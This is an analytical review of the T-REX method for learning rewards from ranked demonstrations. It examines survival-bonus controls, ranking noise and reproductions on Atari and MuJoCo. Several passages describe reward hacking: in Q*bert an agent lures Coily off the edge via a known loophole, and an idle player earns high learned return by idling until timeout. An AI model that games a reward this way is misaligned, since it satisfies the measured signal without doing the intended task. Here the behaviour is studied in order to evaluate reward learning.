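| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 | 600 | 1,032.5 |

The +1 agent outscored D-REX only in Pong. It failed completely in Enduro and Seaquest. The D-REX paper explains that in those two games an agent can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing. The researchers conclude that D-REX rewards behaviour that follows the demonstrator's intention, not just long episodes.

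That conclusion is well supported for Enduro and Seaquest, but less so for the other games. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the +1 agent beat D-REX's best demonstration and reached 73% to 77% of D-REX's score. The paper gives no standard deviations for the +1 agent, and the scores come from only the best of three runs, so gaps of that size could be partly luck. The gap is clearer in Space Invaders, where the +1 agent fell well short of the best demonstration and reached only 56% of D-REX's score.

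The control is also limited as evidence about T-REX because it compared the constant reward with rewards learned from D-REX's demonstrations and automatic rankings, not with the original T-REX rewards. D-REX had an added advantage because its training data included recordings of an idle player, ranked last, and idling was why the +1 agent failed in Enduro and Seaquest. T-REX had no such recordings but still scored 586.8 in Enduro and 747.3 in Seaquest. Its ordinary demonstrations were apparently enough to teach it to reward playing more than idling, at least in the best run.

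However, the +1 agent doesn't use demonstrations or rankings, so its scores can also be compared directly with T-REX's. Both sets of agents trained with PPO for 50 million frames, and both sets of results are the best of three runs. The +1 scores are averages over 20 games and the T-REX scores over 30, which matters little. A control run alongside the original experiments would be a better comparison, but the differences in Beam Rider and Q\*bert are far too large for small differences in setup to explain.

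On this comparison, the +1 agent would have beaten T-REX's best demonstration in five of the seven games. The margins in Pong and Space Invaders are too small to mean much, but those in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert are large. In Beam Rider, the +1 agent also scored 67% more than T-REX. So T-REX's win over the best demonstration in that game is not evidence that it learned anything from the ranking.

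The +1 agent's score is a better standard than the best demonstration for judging what the learned reward contributed. T-REX exceeded it in every game in the table except Beam Rider. In Breakout, T-REX scored 3.2 times as much as the +1 agent. Even if the two unreported runs had scored nothing, T-REX's average over three runs would have been at least 74, compared with the +1 agent's 68.85. This large gain over a plain survival bonus is interesting because survival and scoring go together in Breakout.

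### How did the agent score 32,345.8 in Q\*bert?

In Q\*bert, a snake called Coily chases the player around the pyramid. Brown and colleagues found that the trained policy scored repeatedly by luring Coily into jumping off the edge. None of the demonstrations showed this behaviour. The researchers were surprised by such a high score because the learned reward had extrapolated poorly.

The D-REX agent scored 22,543.8 on Q\*bert by exploiting what the D-REX paper calls a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points. T-REX probably exploited the same loophole. The D-REX researchers left Q\*bert out when they averaged their gains across the Atari games. T-REX's score averaged 8.5 times the best demonstration's across the seven games where a ratio is meaningful, but leaving out Q\*bert lowers that average to 3.2 times.

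The Q\*bert result still counts as a win by the experiment's standard, because the true reward was the game's score and the policy earned a high one. But Brown and colleagues set out to infer what the demonstrators were trying to do, and a high score isn't good evidence that T-REX did that.

The attention maps suggest that the network had instead learned to reward progress through the levels. The screen with the highest learned reward came from the second level, where the steps of the pyramid change from yellow to blue, and the network's output depended mainly on the steps. Such a reward gives the agent no obvious reason to keep luring Coily off the edge.

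Survival does give the agent a reason to get rid of Coily, who is a threat to the player. Without him, the agent should last longer and collect more of the positive per-step rewards, and the points would be a by-product. This is speculative, but it fits well with the +1 agent's score of 17,073.75, since that agent was rewarded only for surviving and still far outscored the demonstrations. The D-REX paper doesn't describe how the +1 agent played. Recordings of its games would show whether it used the same trick.

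Two further results suggest that Q\*bert scores are weak evidence of the quality of the learned reward. When human judges supplied the ranking and got 75.9% of the pairs right, T-REX scored 66,082, about twice as much as with the correct ranking. This is probably because PPO happened to find the trick earlier or learned to repeat it more reliably, not because the ranking errors produced a better reward. When trained on human demonstrations, T-REX scored 6,869.2, only 40% of what the +1 agent earned with no demonstrations.

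The Q\*bert result is better evidence of PPO's ability to find strategies that nobody showed it. That ability can be useful, but it also makes a learned reward risky to optimise. In Q\*bert, the researchers could check the score to confirm that a behaviour absent from every demonstration earned points. On a task without a score, they would have had to judge by watching whether such a behaviour was an improvement or the result of a fault in the reward.

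### What did the screen give away?

Brown and colleagues masked the score because they were concerned that the network might learn to rely on it alone, for example by recognising how many digits it had.

Michaud and colleagues later found that reward networks do use this shortcut when it is available. Their Seaquest network, trained to predict the points scored at each step, depended most consistently on the score display. It didn't need to decode the digits, because a change in those pixels was enough to show that the player had just scored. Their Breakout network relied on the ball instead, because Breakout doesn't update the displayed score until one step after the player earns the points.

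When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. In Seaquest, an agent trained on the network's reward scored 712 with the score displayed and 540 without it. But an agent trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934, so the network losing its shortcut can't explain the whole drop under the learned reward. Relative to the true-reward agent, the learned-reward agent did better without the display, reaching 58% of its score, compared with 41% when the score was shown.

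These networks learned from the exact points at each step, while T-REX learns from the order of snippets, so the finding doesn't transfer directly. The shortcut would probably be even easier for T-REX, because it could rank whichever snippet shows the larger score higher, whereas a network that predicts points has to detect when the score changes. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari, as Brown and colleagues had already done.

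Masking the score leaves plenty of other signs of progress. Some are harmless parts of the game, such as the missing bricks in Breakout or the destroyed aliens in Space Invaders.

The odometer in Enduro is more questionable. Brown and colleagues hid the car's position in the race but not the odometer, and the attention maps show that the learned reward depended partly on the odometer in both the highest-reward and lowest-reward screens. A car that goes farther will usually overtake more rivals, so a network that used the odometer could have ranked the drivers fairly well without learning much from how they drove.

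The odometer probably isn't the whole explanation, because the network also responded to the player's car and the cars around it. The highest-reward screen showed the player overtaking a rival, and the lowest-reward screen showed the player falling behind. Covering the odometer and retraining would show how much it mattered. If the agent still scored several hundred points, Enduro would be very good evidence for T-REX, because the +1 agent scored zero there.

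The D-REX networks, which trained with the same masks, picked up some odder cues. In Enduro, the highest-reward screen showed the lighting change as the car moved between sections of the track. In Pong, the network responded to artefacts outside the playing field as well as to the ball and paddles. The published T-REX maps don't show these cues, but they cover only two screens per game, so the T-REX networks could still have used them.

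Such cues could also strengthen the incentive to survive. Except in Enduro, T-REX's sampling rule already biases the network toward giving later screens a higher reward. If a screen shows how long the game has lasted, an agent can earn more per step just by surviving until later screens appear. The +1 agent wouldn't reveal this effect, because its reward per step is constant.

### Could the control penalty have taught the robots to move?

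The locomotion agents were trained without a sigmoid on their reward but with the control penalty on large joint forces. Brown and colleagues found that an agent trained on the penalty alone didn't learn to move forward, though they report no distances for this test.

The agent's failure to move is unsurprising because it was trained only on the penalty, which is smallest when the robot applies no force. The test also doesn't show what the penalty contributed when combined with the learned reward. The penalty might have helped the agents find steadier gaits. On Ant, where the learned reward seems to have been a poor guide, it might also have discouraged the agent from trying larger movements. An agent trained on the learned reward without the penalty would have been a more useful comparison.

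The penalty also qualifies the claim that T-REX learns without access to the true reward. The true return in these tasks also penalizes force, so T-REX was given one component of the true reward directly. But the researchers judged the agents by distance, and the penalty doesn't indicate which direction to move.

A reward for staying alive can't explain much of the locomotion either. Zheng and colleagues added a constant survival bonus to the true reward in MuJoCo and found that it helped on Hopper, but they point out that the bonus alone would fail completely because it doesn't encourage the agent to move forward. A Hopper that stays upright has more time to travel, so better balance may explain some of T-REX's gains on that robot. But a robot rewarded only for balance could stand still, and T-REX's Hopper travelled two to four times as far as its best demonstration.

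### Which wins still depend on the ranking?

Survival is the most serious of the four explanations because an experiment supports it and the effect is large. It is enough to discount the Beam Rider win, and together with the loophole it makes Q\*bert weak evidence that T-REX learned the intended task. In Pong, T-REX beat the +1 agent by only 3.3 points, and the learned reward already appeared to favour long rallies. The control penalty explains very little.

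The wins in Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are harder to explain away, because T-REX beat both the best demonstration and the +1 agent in all four. Breakout and Enduro are the most convincing, since both results would hold if averaged over the three runs, although the odometer leaves some doubt about Enduro. In Seaquest, the +1 agent scored 1, so survival is very unlikely to explain the win, but T-REX's lead over the best demonstration was small and may not hold for an average run.

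A better control would shuffle the ranking at random, removing the information about which runs were better, and keep everything else the same. The network would train on the same demonstrations with the same parts of the screen masked, the sampling rule would still favour later snippets, and PPO would still receive positive rewards. If the resulting agents still beat the best demonstration, the ranking couldn't be the reason, and if they didn't, survival and screen cues alone wouldn't be enough. Brown and colleagues didn't run this control on Atari, but they did test rankings that were partly wrong.

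## How much error in the rankings can the method absorb?

Brown and colleagues deliberately added ranking errors in only one robot task, where T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of the pairs being in the wrong order. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they got 12% to 41% of the pairs wrong, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Those wins may overstate its tolerance, because two of them were in Beam Rider and Q\*bert, where an agent can score well just by staying alive. Its tolerance also depends on which pairs are wrong.

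### Swapping neighbours in Hopper

Brown and colleagues put the nine stage 1 Hopper demonstrations in the correct order, then repeatedly swapped neighbouring ones at random. They measured the noise as the share of pairs whose order no longer matched the true returns, and averaged nine runs at each noise level. Performance declined gradually as the noise increased, and they describe the method as relatively robust to noise of up to about 15%.

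Nine demonstrations make 36 pairs, so 15% means five or six wrong pairs. These are mild errors. Swapping two neighbours in a correct list reverses only one pair, the one whose order matters least, because no other demonstration falls between them in quality. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also identifies a swap of two adjacent items as the least harmful way to break an order, in a proof about a different ranking loss.

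Larger mistakes reverse many pairs at once. Moving the worst of the nine demonstrations to the top reverses eight pairs (22%), and swapping the best and the worst reverses 15 (42%). With only five wrong pairs, no demonstration can be more than five places from its correct position. The Hopper test therefore doesn't show what happens if someone ranks one of the worst demonstrations first but orders the others correctly.

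Testing on Hopper stage 1 also left a wide margin for error. With the correct ranking, T-REX travelled 4.1 times as far as the best demonstration, so it could have lost half that distance and still gone twice as far as that demonstration.

### Ranking demonstrations by age

A learner usually gets better with practice, so the order of its attempts provides an imperfect ranking without anyone having to rank them. Brown and colleagues tested this on the same locomotion demonstrations, ranking them from earliest to latest in the PPO training run that produced them. The table gives the average distance travelled, with standard deviations for both versions of T-REX.

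| Body and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 ± 1.89 | 51.39 ± 4.52 | +10% |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 ± 10.96 | 54.90 ± 2.29 | −11% |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 ± 3.84 | 154.67 ± 57.43 | +8% |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 ± 3.21 | 10.66 ± 3.76 | −30% |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 ± 1.68 | 11.41 ± 0.56 | +13% |
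| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 ± 0.37 | 11.17 ± 0.60 | −29% |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 ± 2.86 | 5.55 ± 5.86 | +13% |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 ± 2.50 | 1.28 ± 0.28 | −83% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in the same seven of eight stages with either ranking, and its agents travelled farther with the time-based ranking than with the correct one in four of the eight. The largest losses were in Hopper stages 1 and 3 and in Ant stage 2, the one stage where T-REX also failed with the correct ranking. In HalfCheetah stage 3 the average distance rose slightly, but the standard deviation grew from 3.84 to 57.43, so some agents must have done much worse than others.

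Brown and colleagues state that the time-based policies outperformed BCO and GAIL everywhere except Ant stage 2. In their own results, however, GAIL also travelled farther than the time-based T-REX agent in Hopper stage 3, by 12.63 units to 11.17.

The paper doesn't report how accurate the time-based rankings were, so it is hard to tell from these results whether T-REX tolerated many errors or encountered few. The researchers chose each stage's demonstrations by true return, which probably made the time order less accurate than it would be for a full training run. A late attempt is among the worst nine only if it went unusually badly, yet ranking by time puts it near the top.

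The demonstrator also suited this approach well. PPO was training on the true reward, so it strongly tended to improve. A person learning a task may plateau, get tired or try a new technique that temporarily worsens their performance.

### Rankings from crowd workers

The most realistic test used human judgments. Brown and colleagues showed the 12 PPO demonstrations for each Atari game in pairs to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two videos side by side and chose the better performance or "Not Sure".

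The researchers collected six labels for each pair and used the most common one. They dropped a pair if the most common label was tied or was "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game. They expected the labels to be a worst case, because the workers hadn't played the demonstrated games and some might have answered at random.

In the table, accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs that the workers ordered correctly. The T-REX scores are again the best of three training runs, each averaged over 30 games.

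| Game | Accuracy | Pairs kept | Wrong pairs | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 59 | 7 | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 59 | 9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 56 | 11 | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | 54 | 11 | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 58 | 13 | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
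| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 58 | 14 | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 54 | 20 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 58 | 24 | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |

The paper's main text gives the workers' accuracy as 63% to 88%. That range leaves out Enduro, where the workers ordered 34 of 58 pairs correctly (58.6%) and their ranking hurt performance the most. Guessing would get 29 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the pairs were independent, so their Enduro ranking was barely distinguishable from chance.

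The accuracy of the workers' rankings doesn't by itself predict how well the agent did. Pong and Seaquest each had 11 wrong pairs, but T-REX beat the best demonstration in Seaquest and fell to −13.0 in Pong. The workers were only slightly more accurate in Beam Rider than in Enduro, yet T-REX scored a little higher in Beam Rider than it had with a perfect ranking. In Q\*bert, its score doubled to 66,082 with 14 pairs wrong.

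Each score is the best of three runs, so the failures are more certain than the wins. All three Enduro agents must have averaged 0.03 or less, and all three Pong agents −13.0 or less. The Seaquest win is the least certain, since the best run beat the best demonstration by only 55 points.

Beam Rider and Q\*bert probably make T-REX look more tolerant of ranking errors than it is, because the agent rewarded only for surviving beat the best demonstration in both games without any ranking. In the other six games, T-REX beat the best demonstration in the three with the most accurate rankings (80% to 88%) and fell short in the other three (59% to 80%). This fits better with the idea that accuracy matters, but T-REX also fell short in Hero with a perfect ranking, and the accuracies in Seaquest (80.4%) and Pong (79.6%) are too close to explain their different results.

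In the other Atari games, the sampling rule favours later screens even when a label is wrong, so the network still learns to reward progress through the game. Enduro also differs in that it compares whole runs, so its network had to learn from bad labels without this bias towards later screens.

Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of the learned reward's quality. Tien and colleagues later found that label noise can ruin the policy while the reward network's test accuracy stays high. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that, for language models, a reward model's accuracy on one standard benchmark correlated negatively with how much the trained model improved. Accuracy weights every pair equally, but some mistakes change the agent's behaviour far more than others.

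### Why random errors preserve the order

There is a mathematical reason to expect some tolerance. The usual model of noisy labels, which *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also uses, reverses each label independently with the same probability ε. Let *q* be the probability that the label favours snippet B over snippet A when the ranking is correct. It can be less than 1, because snippets inherit the rank of the whole run. After the random reversals, the probability becomes

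q′ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(q − ½).

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q′ is on the same side of ½ as q. The better snippet is still labelled as better more than half the time, but by a smaller margin.

With enough data, as with mislabelled snippets, the loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability matches the labels, here q′. B's predicted return is then higher than A's by log(q′ / (1 − q′)). For q = 0.9, this gives:

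| Labels reversed (ε) | Probability that the label favours B (q′) | Difference in predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

At 40% noise, the network still ranks B higher, but the difference is only about a seventh of its original size. At 50% it has nothing to learn from, and above that it learns to rank B lower.

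T-REX doesn't correct for this shrinkage, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction used when training language models on preferences. It subtracts ε times the loss for the reversed label from (1 − ε) times the loss for the given label, then divides by 1 − 2ε. The correction requires knowing ε and is undefined when ε is 50%, because the divisor is zero.

Label noise shrinks large differences in learned return proportionally more than small ones, so it may change which trajectory has the highest learned return, which uniform shrinkage would not. Take three snippets with true returns of 0, 1 and 2, whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With 20% of the labels reversed, the best-fitting difference in learned return falls from 1 to 0.57 for each neighbouring pair, and from 2 to 0.99 for the first and last. No three returns can satisfy all of these,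 because two steps of 0.57 add up to 1.14. The network can only approximate these differences, so the learned reward is no longer just a scaled-down copy of the true one.

Shrinkage may also explain the contrast between Beam Rider and Enduro. On Atari, the sigmoid turns the network's output into a positive reward. As label noise makes the outputs for different screens more alike, the agent's reward approaches a constant, which mainly encourages it to survive. The agent trained on a constant reward did better than T-REX in Beam Rider and scored zero in Enduro. T-REX's score likewise rose slightly in Beam Rider when the rankings were only 63.0% accurate, and collapsed in Enduro when they were only 58.6% accurate. This explanation is an inference from the scores, since Brown and colleagues don't report how the agents behaved.

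### What twelve demonstrations can't average out

The derivation describes an average over a very large number of labels. T-REX has few independent ones. With 12 demonstrations, each takes part in 11 comparisons. If a demonstration is truly better than *w* of the others, the labels credit it with this many wins on average:

(1 − ε)w + ε(11 − w) = 11ε + (1 − 2ε)w.

These win counts matter because, if the network is flexible enough to produce any set of totals, the loss is lowest when its totals put the demonstrations in order of their wins. (At that point, each demonstration's predicted number of wins equals its number in the labels, and a higher total always means more predicted wins.)

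With 20% of the labels reversed, the best demonstration averages 8.8 wins and the worst 2.2. The difference in wins between two demonstrations has a standard deviation of about 2, so the best and worst will almost always stay in the right order. Neighbours differ by only 0.6 wins on average, so they will often swap places. The damage from independent errors is therefore mostly the mild kind that the Hopper experiment tested.

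If the ranking reverses a pair of demonstrations, every snippet pair taken from them has the wrong label too, so snippets don't solve the shortage of labels. Averaging the outputs of the five networks used for each robot can't remove the mistake either, because all five learned from the same ranking.

By contrast, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its main scaling trend persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 fixed labels were wrong. The fit was slightly worse than with clean labels, and the paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

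T-REX's network has to score states from their features, so it can't give each run an arbitrary total, and this keeps it from simply learning the wrong order. If five of 36 pairs are ranked wrongly and those errors follow no pattern, a simple feature such as forward speed may still explain the other 31. To fit the five as well, the network would have to memorise details of particular runs. This protection depends on the errors having no pattern.

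People's errors often have a pattern. If workers prefer a racing car that avoids collisions, even when it overtakes fewer rivals, their mistakes will all favor caution, and the network will learn to reward it. More workers won't help if they share the preference, because a majority vote removes only the errors on which people disagree.

The Enduro labels suggest that the workers often agreed on the wrong answer. Six people guessing independently between two videos would split three to three on about 31% of pairs, or about 20 of the 66. The researchers dropped only eight Enduro pairs, including any on which "Not Sure" won. This isn't conclusive, because a few "Not Sure" votes could have broken some of the ties.

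People are also more likely to confuse two similar runs than two very different ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this by dividing the difference in return by a "temperature" before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. Doubling the temperature lowers the accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%, and lowers it by less on a pair where accuracy was already close to 50%. With unlimited labels, doubling the temperature would only halve the scale of the learned reward, which would still rank every pair the same way. In the paper's gridworld experiment, a 10% rise in temperature made no difference to its method, but doubling the temperature reduced the agent's true return.

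### Wrong labels in later control experiments

Two recent papers report tests of methods that use the same Bradley–Terry loss, with a fixed share of labels reversed at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested PEBBLE, which collects comparisons while the agent trains. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, tested the Preference Transformer, which learns a reward from 100 to 500 comparisons labelled by people and then trains a policy on existing recordings. The rows use different scoring scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

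| Method and task | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Walker | – | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
| PEBBLE, HalfCheetah | – | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped | – | 268 | 175 | 130 | 98 |
| Preference Transformer, Hopper, mixed recordings | 74 | 86 | 50 | – | 59 |
| Preference Transformer, Hopper, with expert recordings | 90 | 79 | 68 | – | 53 |
| Preference Transformer, Walker2d, mixed recordings | 74 | 75 | 72 | – | 62 |
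| Preference Transformer, Walker2d, with expert recordings | 110 | 110 | 109 | – | 94 |
| Preference Transformer, Kitchen, partial | 59 | 59 | 59 | – | 51 |
| Preference Transformer, Kitchen, mixed | 53 | 53 | 45 | – | 50 |

PEBBLE lost 63% to 85% of its return as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 40%. The Preference Transformer lost only 7% to 41% as added errors rose from zero to 40%, and the decline was uneven. In Hopper with mixed recordings, for example, it scored higher at 10% than with no added errors, and higher at 40% than at 20%. Such reversals are unsurprising because the standard deviations in that task were around 20 points.

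The Preference Transformer's apparent robustness comes partly from how it trains the policy. An offline algorithm learns from recorded behaviour and tends to stay close to it, so good recordings can produce a good policy even if the reward is poor. In Walker2d with expert recordings, the correlation between learned and true rewards at individual steps fell from 0.50 to 0.11 when 20% of the labels were wrong, but the policy's score hardly changed. T-REX's PPO agents learn by acting, without expert recordings to keep them close to good behaviour. PEBBLE's agent also learns by acting, so PEBBLE is the more relevant comparison, although it keeps collecting labels on the agent's new behaviour and T-REX doesn't.

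Rajaram and colleagues use the gradient to explain the damage. As the network becomes more confident, predicting a larger difference in return, the update from a correct label shrinks towards zero. The update from a wrong label has the same upper limit as in T-REX, but its size relative to the correct label's update grows without limit.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest modern counterpart to the T-REX locomotion experiments. As a baseline, the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 4,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. They then froze the model and used it to train a policy with PPO. To create labeling errors, they added random noise to the true rewards before using them to label the pairs. The noise had a standard deviation of at most half that of the rewards in the dataset.

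In HalfCheetah, the baseline's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.5% to 85.7%, and the agent's final return fell by 12%, from 5,084 to 4,492. In Walker2d, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 88.3% and the return fell from 2,532 to 2,392, a drop much smaller than the variation between runs. Noise added this way mostly reverses pairs that were nearly equal, so these results support the claim that T-REX tolerates mild errors. They are a weaker test of extrapolation, because the snippets came from expert training runs saved at many levels of skill. Each snippet pair also had its own label, so errors could average out in a way they can't with 36 comparisons.

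Li and colleagues also tested errors that follow a pattern. For one kind, they mislabeled pairs that differed greatly in the forces at the robot's joints and that the reward model was unsure about. In 11 of 12 comparisons, these errors left PEBBLE with a lower return than the same number of random errors did. In Walker, with 30% of the labels wrong, the return was 216, compared with 535 for random errors. The difference in a single comparison is often smaller than the variation between runs, but the direction is consistent.

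Ranking errors can do little harm when the two items being compared are similar. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model judge pairs of images from CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, mostly when the pole was at nearly the same angle in both images. An agent trained on these labels still learned to balance the pole, with a return of −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors failed, with a return of −2,237. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal, the same model got 46.3% of the labels wrong and the agent didn't learn the task.

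## Have the original results been reproduced?

The original results have been only partly reproduced. No published study appears to repeat the T-REX experiments with the original code, demonstrations and settings. The closest tests come from the same research group, which trained new agents on the original demonstrations for five of the eight Atari games, using a modified reward. Of the agents' 20 scores, 18 beat the best demonstration. The evidence for the MuJoCo robots is weaker. In its later papers, the group didn't return to Hero or Ant, where T-REX had failed most clearly.

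An exact rerun would change only the random seeds, so it would test whether the published scores were due to luck. A follow-up that also changes the method can show that the idea works more widely, but if its scores differ from the originals, it is hard to tell whether luck or the change is responsible. When a paper on a competing method runs T-REX as a baseline, it usually uses different demonstrations too, so its scores are even weaker evidence about the originals.

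### An earlier version claimed more

In an earlier version of their paper, Brown and colleagues claimed performance "more than an order of magnitude better" than the best demonstration on multiple Atari and MuJoCo tasks. They toned this down to "often more than twice" the best demonstration's performance in the final abstract, but the scores in the tables stayed the same.

The scores didn't support the bolder claim. Q\*bert was the only task in which T-REX scored more than ten times as high as the best demonstration, and the agent probably did so by exploiting a loophole. The next-highest ratio with PPO demonstrations was 7.0, in Enduro, and no robot travelled more than 4.1 times as far as in its best demonstration.

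The final wording is fair. T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration's performance in ten of 21 tests, which covered the Atari games with PPO or human demonstrations and the locomotion stages.

### New agents trained on the original demonstrations

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), a workshop paper by two of the four T-REX authors, introduced a variant called Bayesian REX. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) presents a fuller version. Both papers list T-REX scores, but these are copied from the original 2019 T-REX paper, so they add no evidence. The useful scores are those of the Bayesian REX agents, which learned from the same 12 demonstrations per game, in the same correct order, and trained with PPO.

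Bayesian REX estimates a range of rewards that fit the ranking, whereas T-REX looks for the single reward network that fits it best. Bayesian REX first trains a network and freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each screen *s* into a list of about 65 numbers, φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s). The method then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many sets of weights *w*, favouring those that explain the 66 comparisons well under the Bradley–Terry model. This sampling procedure repeatedly proposes a small random change to the weights and is more likely to accept it if the fit improves.

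Sampling rewards takes little computation because the features of each demonstration need to be added up only once. Drawing 100,000 rewards takes about five minutes on a laptop. The researchers then trained one agent on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward.

The workshop version reused the networks released with T-REX, so only the last layer was new. It also gave PPO the raw reward, without the sigmoid. The full version trained new networks on the T-REX loss and several other objectives, such as predicting which action the player took between two screens. According to the paper, this combination worked better than the T-REX loss alone.

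| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Workshop version, average reward | Workshop version, most probable reward | Full version, average reward | Full version, most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 878.7 | 1,842.6 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 392.5 | 419.7 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 450.1 | 569.7 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 967.3 | 570.7 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
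| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,437.5 | 1,440.2 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

The two scores that fell short of the best demonstration were 878.7 in Beam Rider and 570.7 in Seaquest. Ten of the 20 scores were higher than T-REX's original score in the same game, even though the original score was the best of three runs.

The Breakout result looks very solid. All four scores fall between 390 and 420, at least 12 times the best demonstration's score and more than five times the 68.85 scored by an agent given a constant reward for staying alive. The Space Invaders result also held up well, with a lowest score of 961.3. In Enduro, all four agents beat the best demonstration, but none matched T-REX's 586.8, and one scored only 135.0. The constant-reward agent scored zero in Enduro, so a reward for survival doesn't explain even the lowest of these scores.

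On Seaquest, T-REX still beats the best demonstration only narrowly, at best. One agent fell short of that demonstration and another beat it by six points, a margin small enough that it could be chance in a 30-game average. Still, if T-REX's two unreported Seaquest runs had each scored only as much as the worst of these four, its three-run average would have been about 630, slightly above the best demonstration.

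The Beam Rider scores differ by a factor of nearly seven. The two highest are close to the 5,583.5 that the constant-reward agent earned without any demonstrations, so they aren't good evidence that T-REX learned this game from the ranking.

These 20 scores are far from independent, because all four agents for a game depend on the same 12 recordings and the two agents within each version share the same features. The score tables give averages over 30 games for each policy but list no repeated training runs, so some of the differences between columns could be due to chance. The papers also tested only the five games in which the original T-REX reward had extrapolated well, leaving out Hero, Pong and Q\*bert, so they are better evidence for individual wins than for the overall count of seven out of eight.

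In the workshop version, agents trained without the sigmoid still beat the best demonstration in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders by wide margins, so wins in those games don't depend on the sigmoid, which could have helped by rewarding survival. However, a learned reward can favour survival even without a sigmoid if it gives most screens a positive score.

### How much of the learned return came from longer games?

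The original extrapolation plots couldn't separate better play from longer games. The full version of Bayesian REX includes the numbers needed to do so for its own learned rewards. The researchers saved four copies of a PPO agent as it trained on the true score, labelled them A to D from worst to best, and calculated the average learned return of each. They also tested a player that never acts. The last column below shows the learned return divided by the length of the game.

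| Game and player | Game score | Steps | Learned return | Learned return per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, A | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Beam Rider, B | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| Beam Rider, C | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 45.5 | 19.0 |
| Beam Rider, D | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 57.6 | 19.4 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 0 | 99,994.0 | 102.5 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, A | 1.9 | 202.7 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
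| Breakout, B | 15.8 | 608.4 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| Breakout, C | 27.7 | 849.3 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Breakout, D | 41.2 | 1,020.8 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Breakout, agent trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 8,780.0 | 98.2 | 11.2 |
| Breakout, idle | 0 | 7,000.0 | 41.2 | 5.9 |

In both games, the return per step rises with each better player from A to D, so the network had learned something about good play besides how long it lasts. But length accounts for more of the increase in total return. In Beam Rider, player D's games were 2.2 times as long as player A's, with 1.6 times the return per step. In Breakout, they were five times as long, with 1.8 times the return per step.

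Game length matters even more when the reward is extrapolated beyond the best demonstration. In Beam Rider, players C and D both outscored the best demonstration's 1,332. D scored 41% more than C, but its learned return per step was only 2% higher. In Breakout, the agent that scored 401 had a lower learned return per step than player D, which scored 41.2. The agent's total learned return was higher because its games lasted more than eight times as long.

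These figures probably overstate the problem for T-REX itself, because Bayesian REX was more likely to learn to reward long games. It fits the last layer by comparing whole demonstrations, which differ in length, while T-REX compares snippets of equal length in every game except Enduro. It also rejects any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return, so even the worst play must average zero or more per step. Its features were trained partly to predict the time between two screens, and the researchers noticed that many of the Breakout features tracked elapsed time.

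The idle player's results confirm that these rewards had a loophole. In Beam Rider, the idle player scored no points but had a higher learned return than any of the four PPO players, because it received a small learned reward on every step until the emulator timed out.

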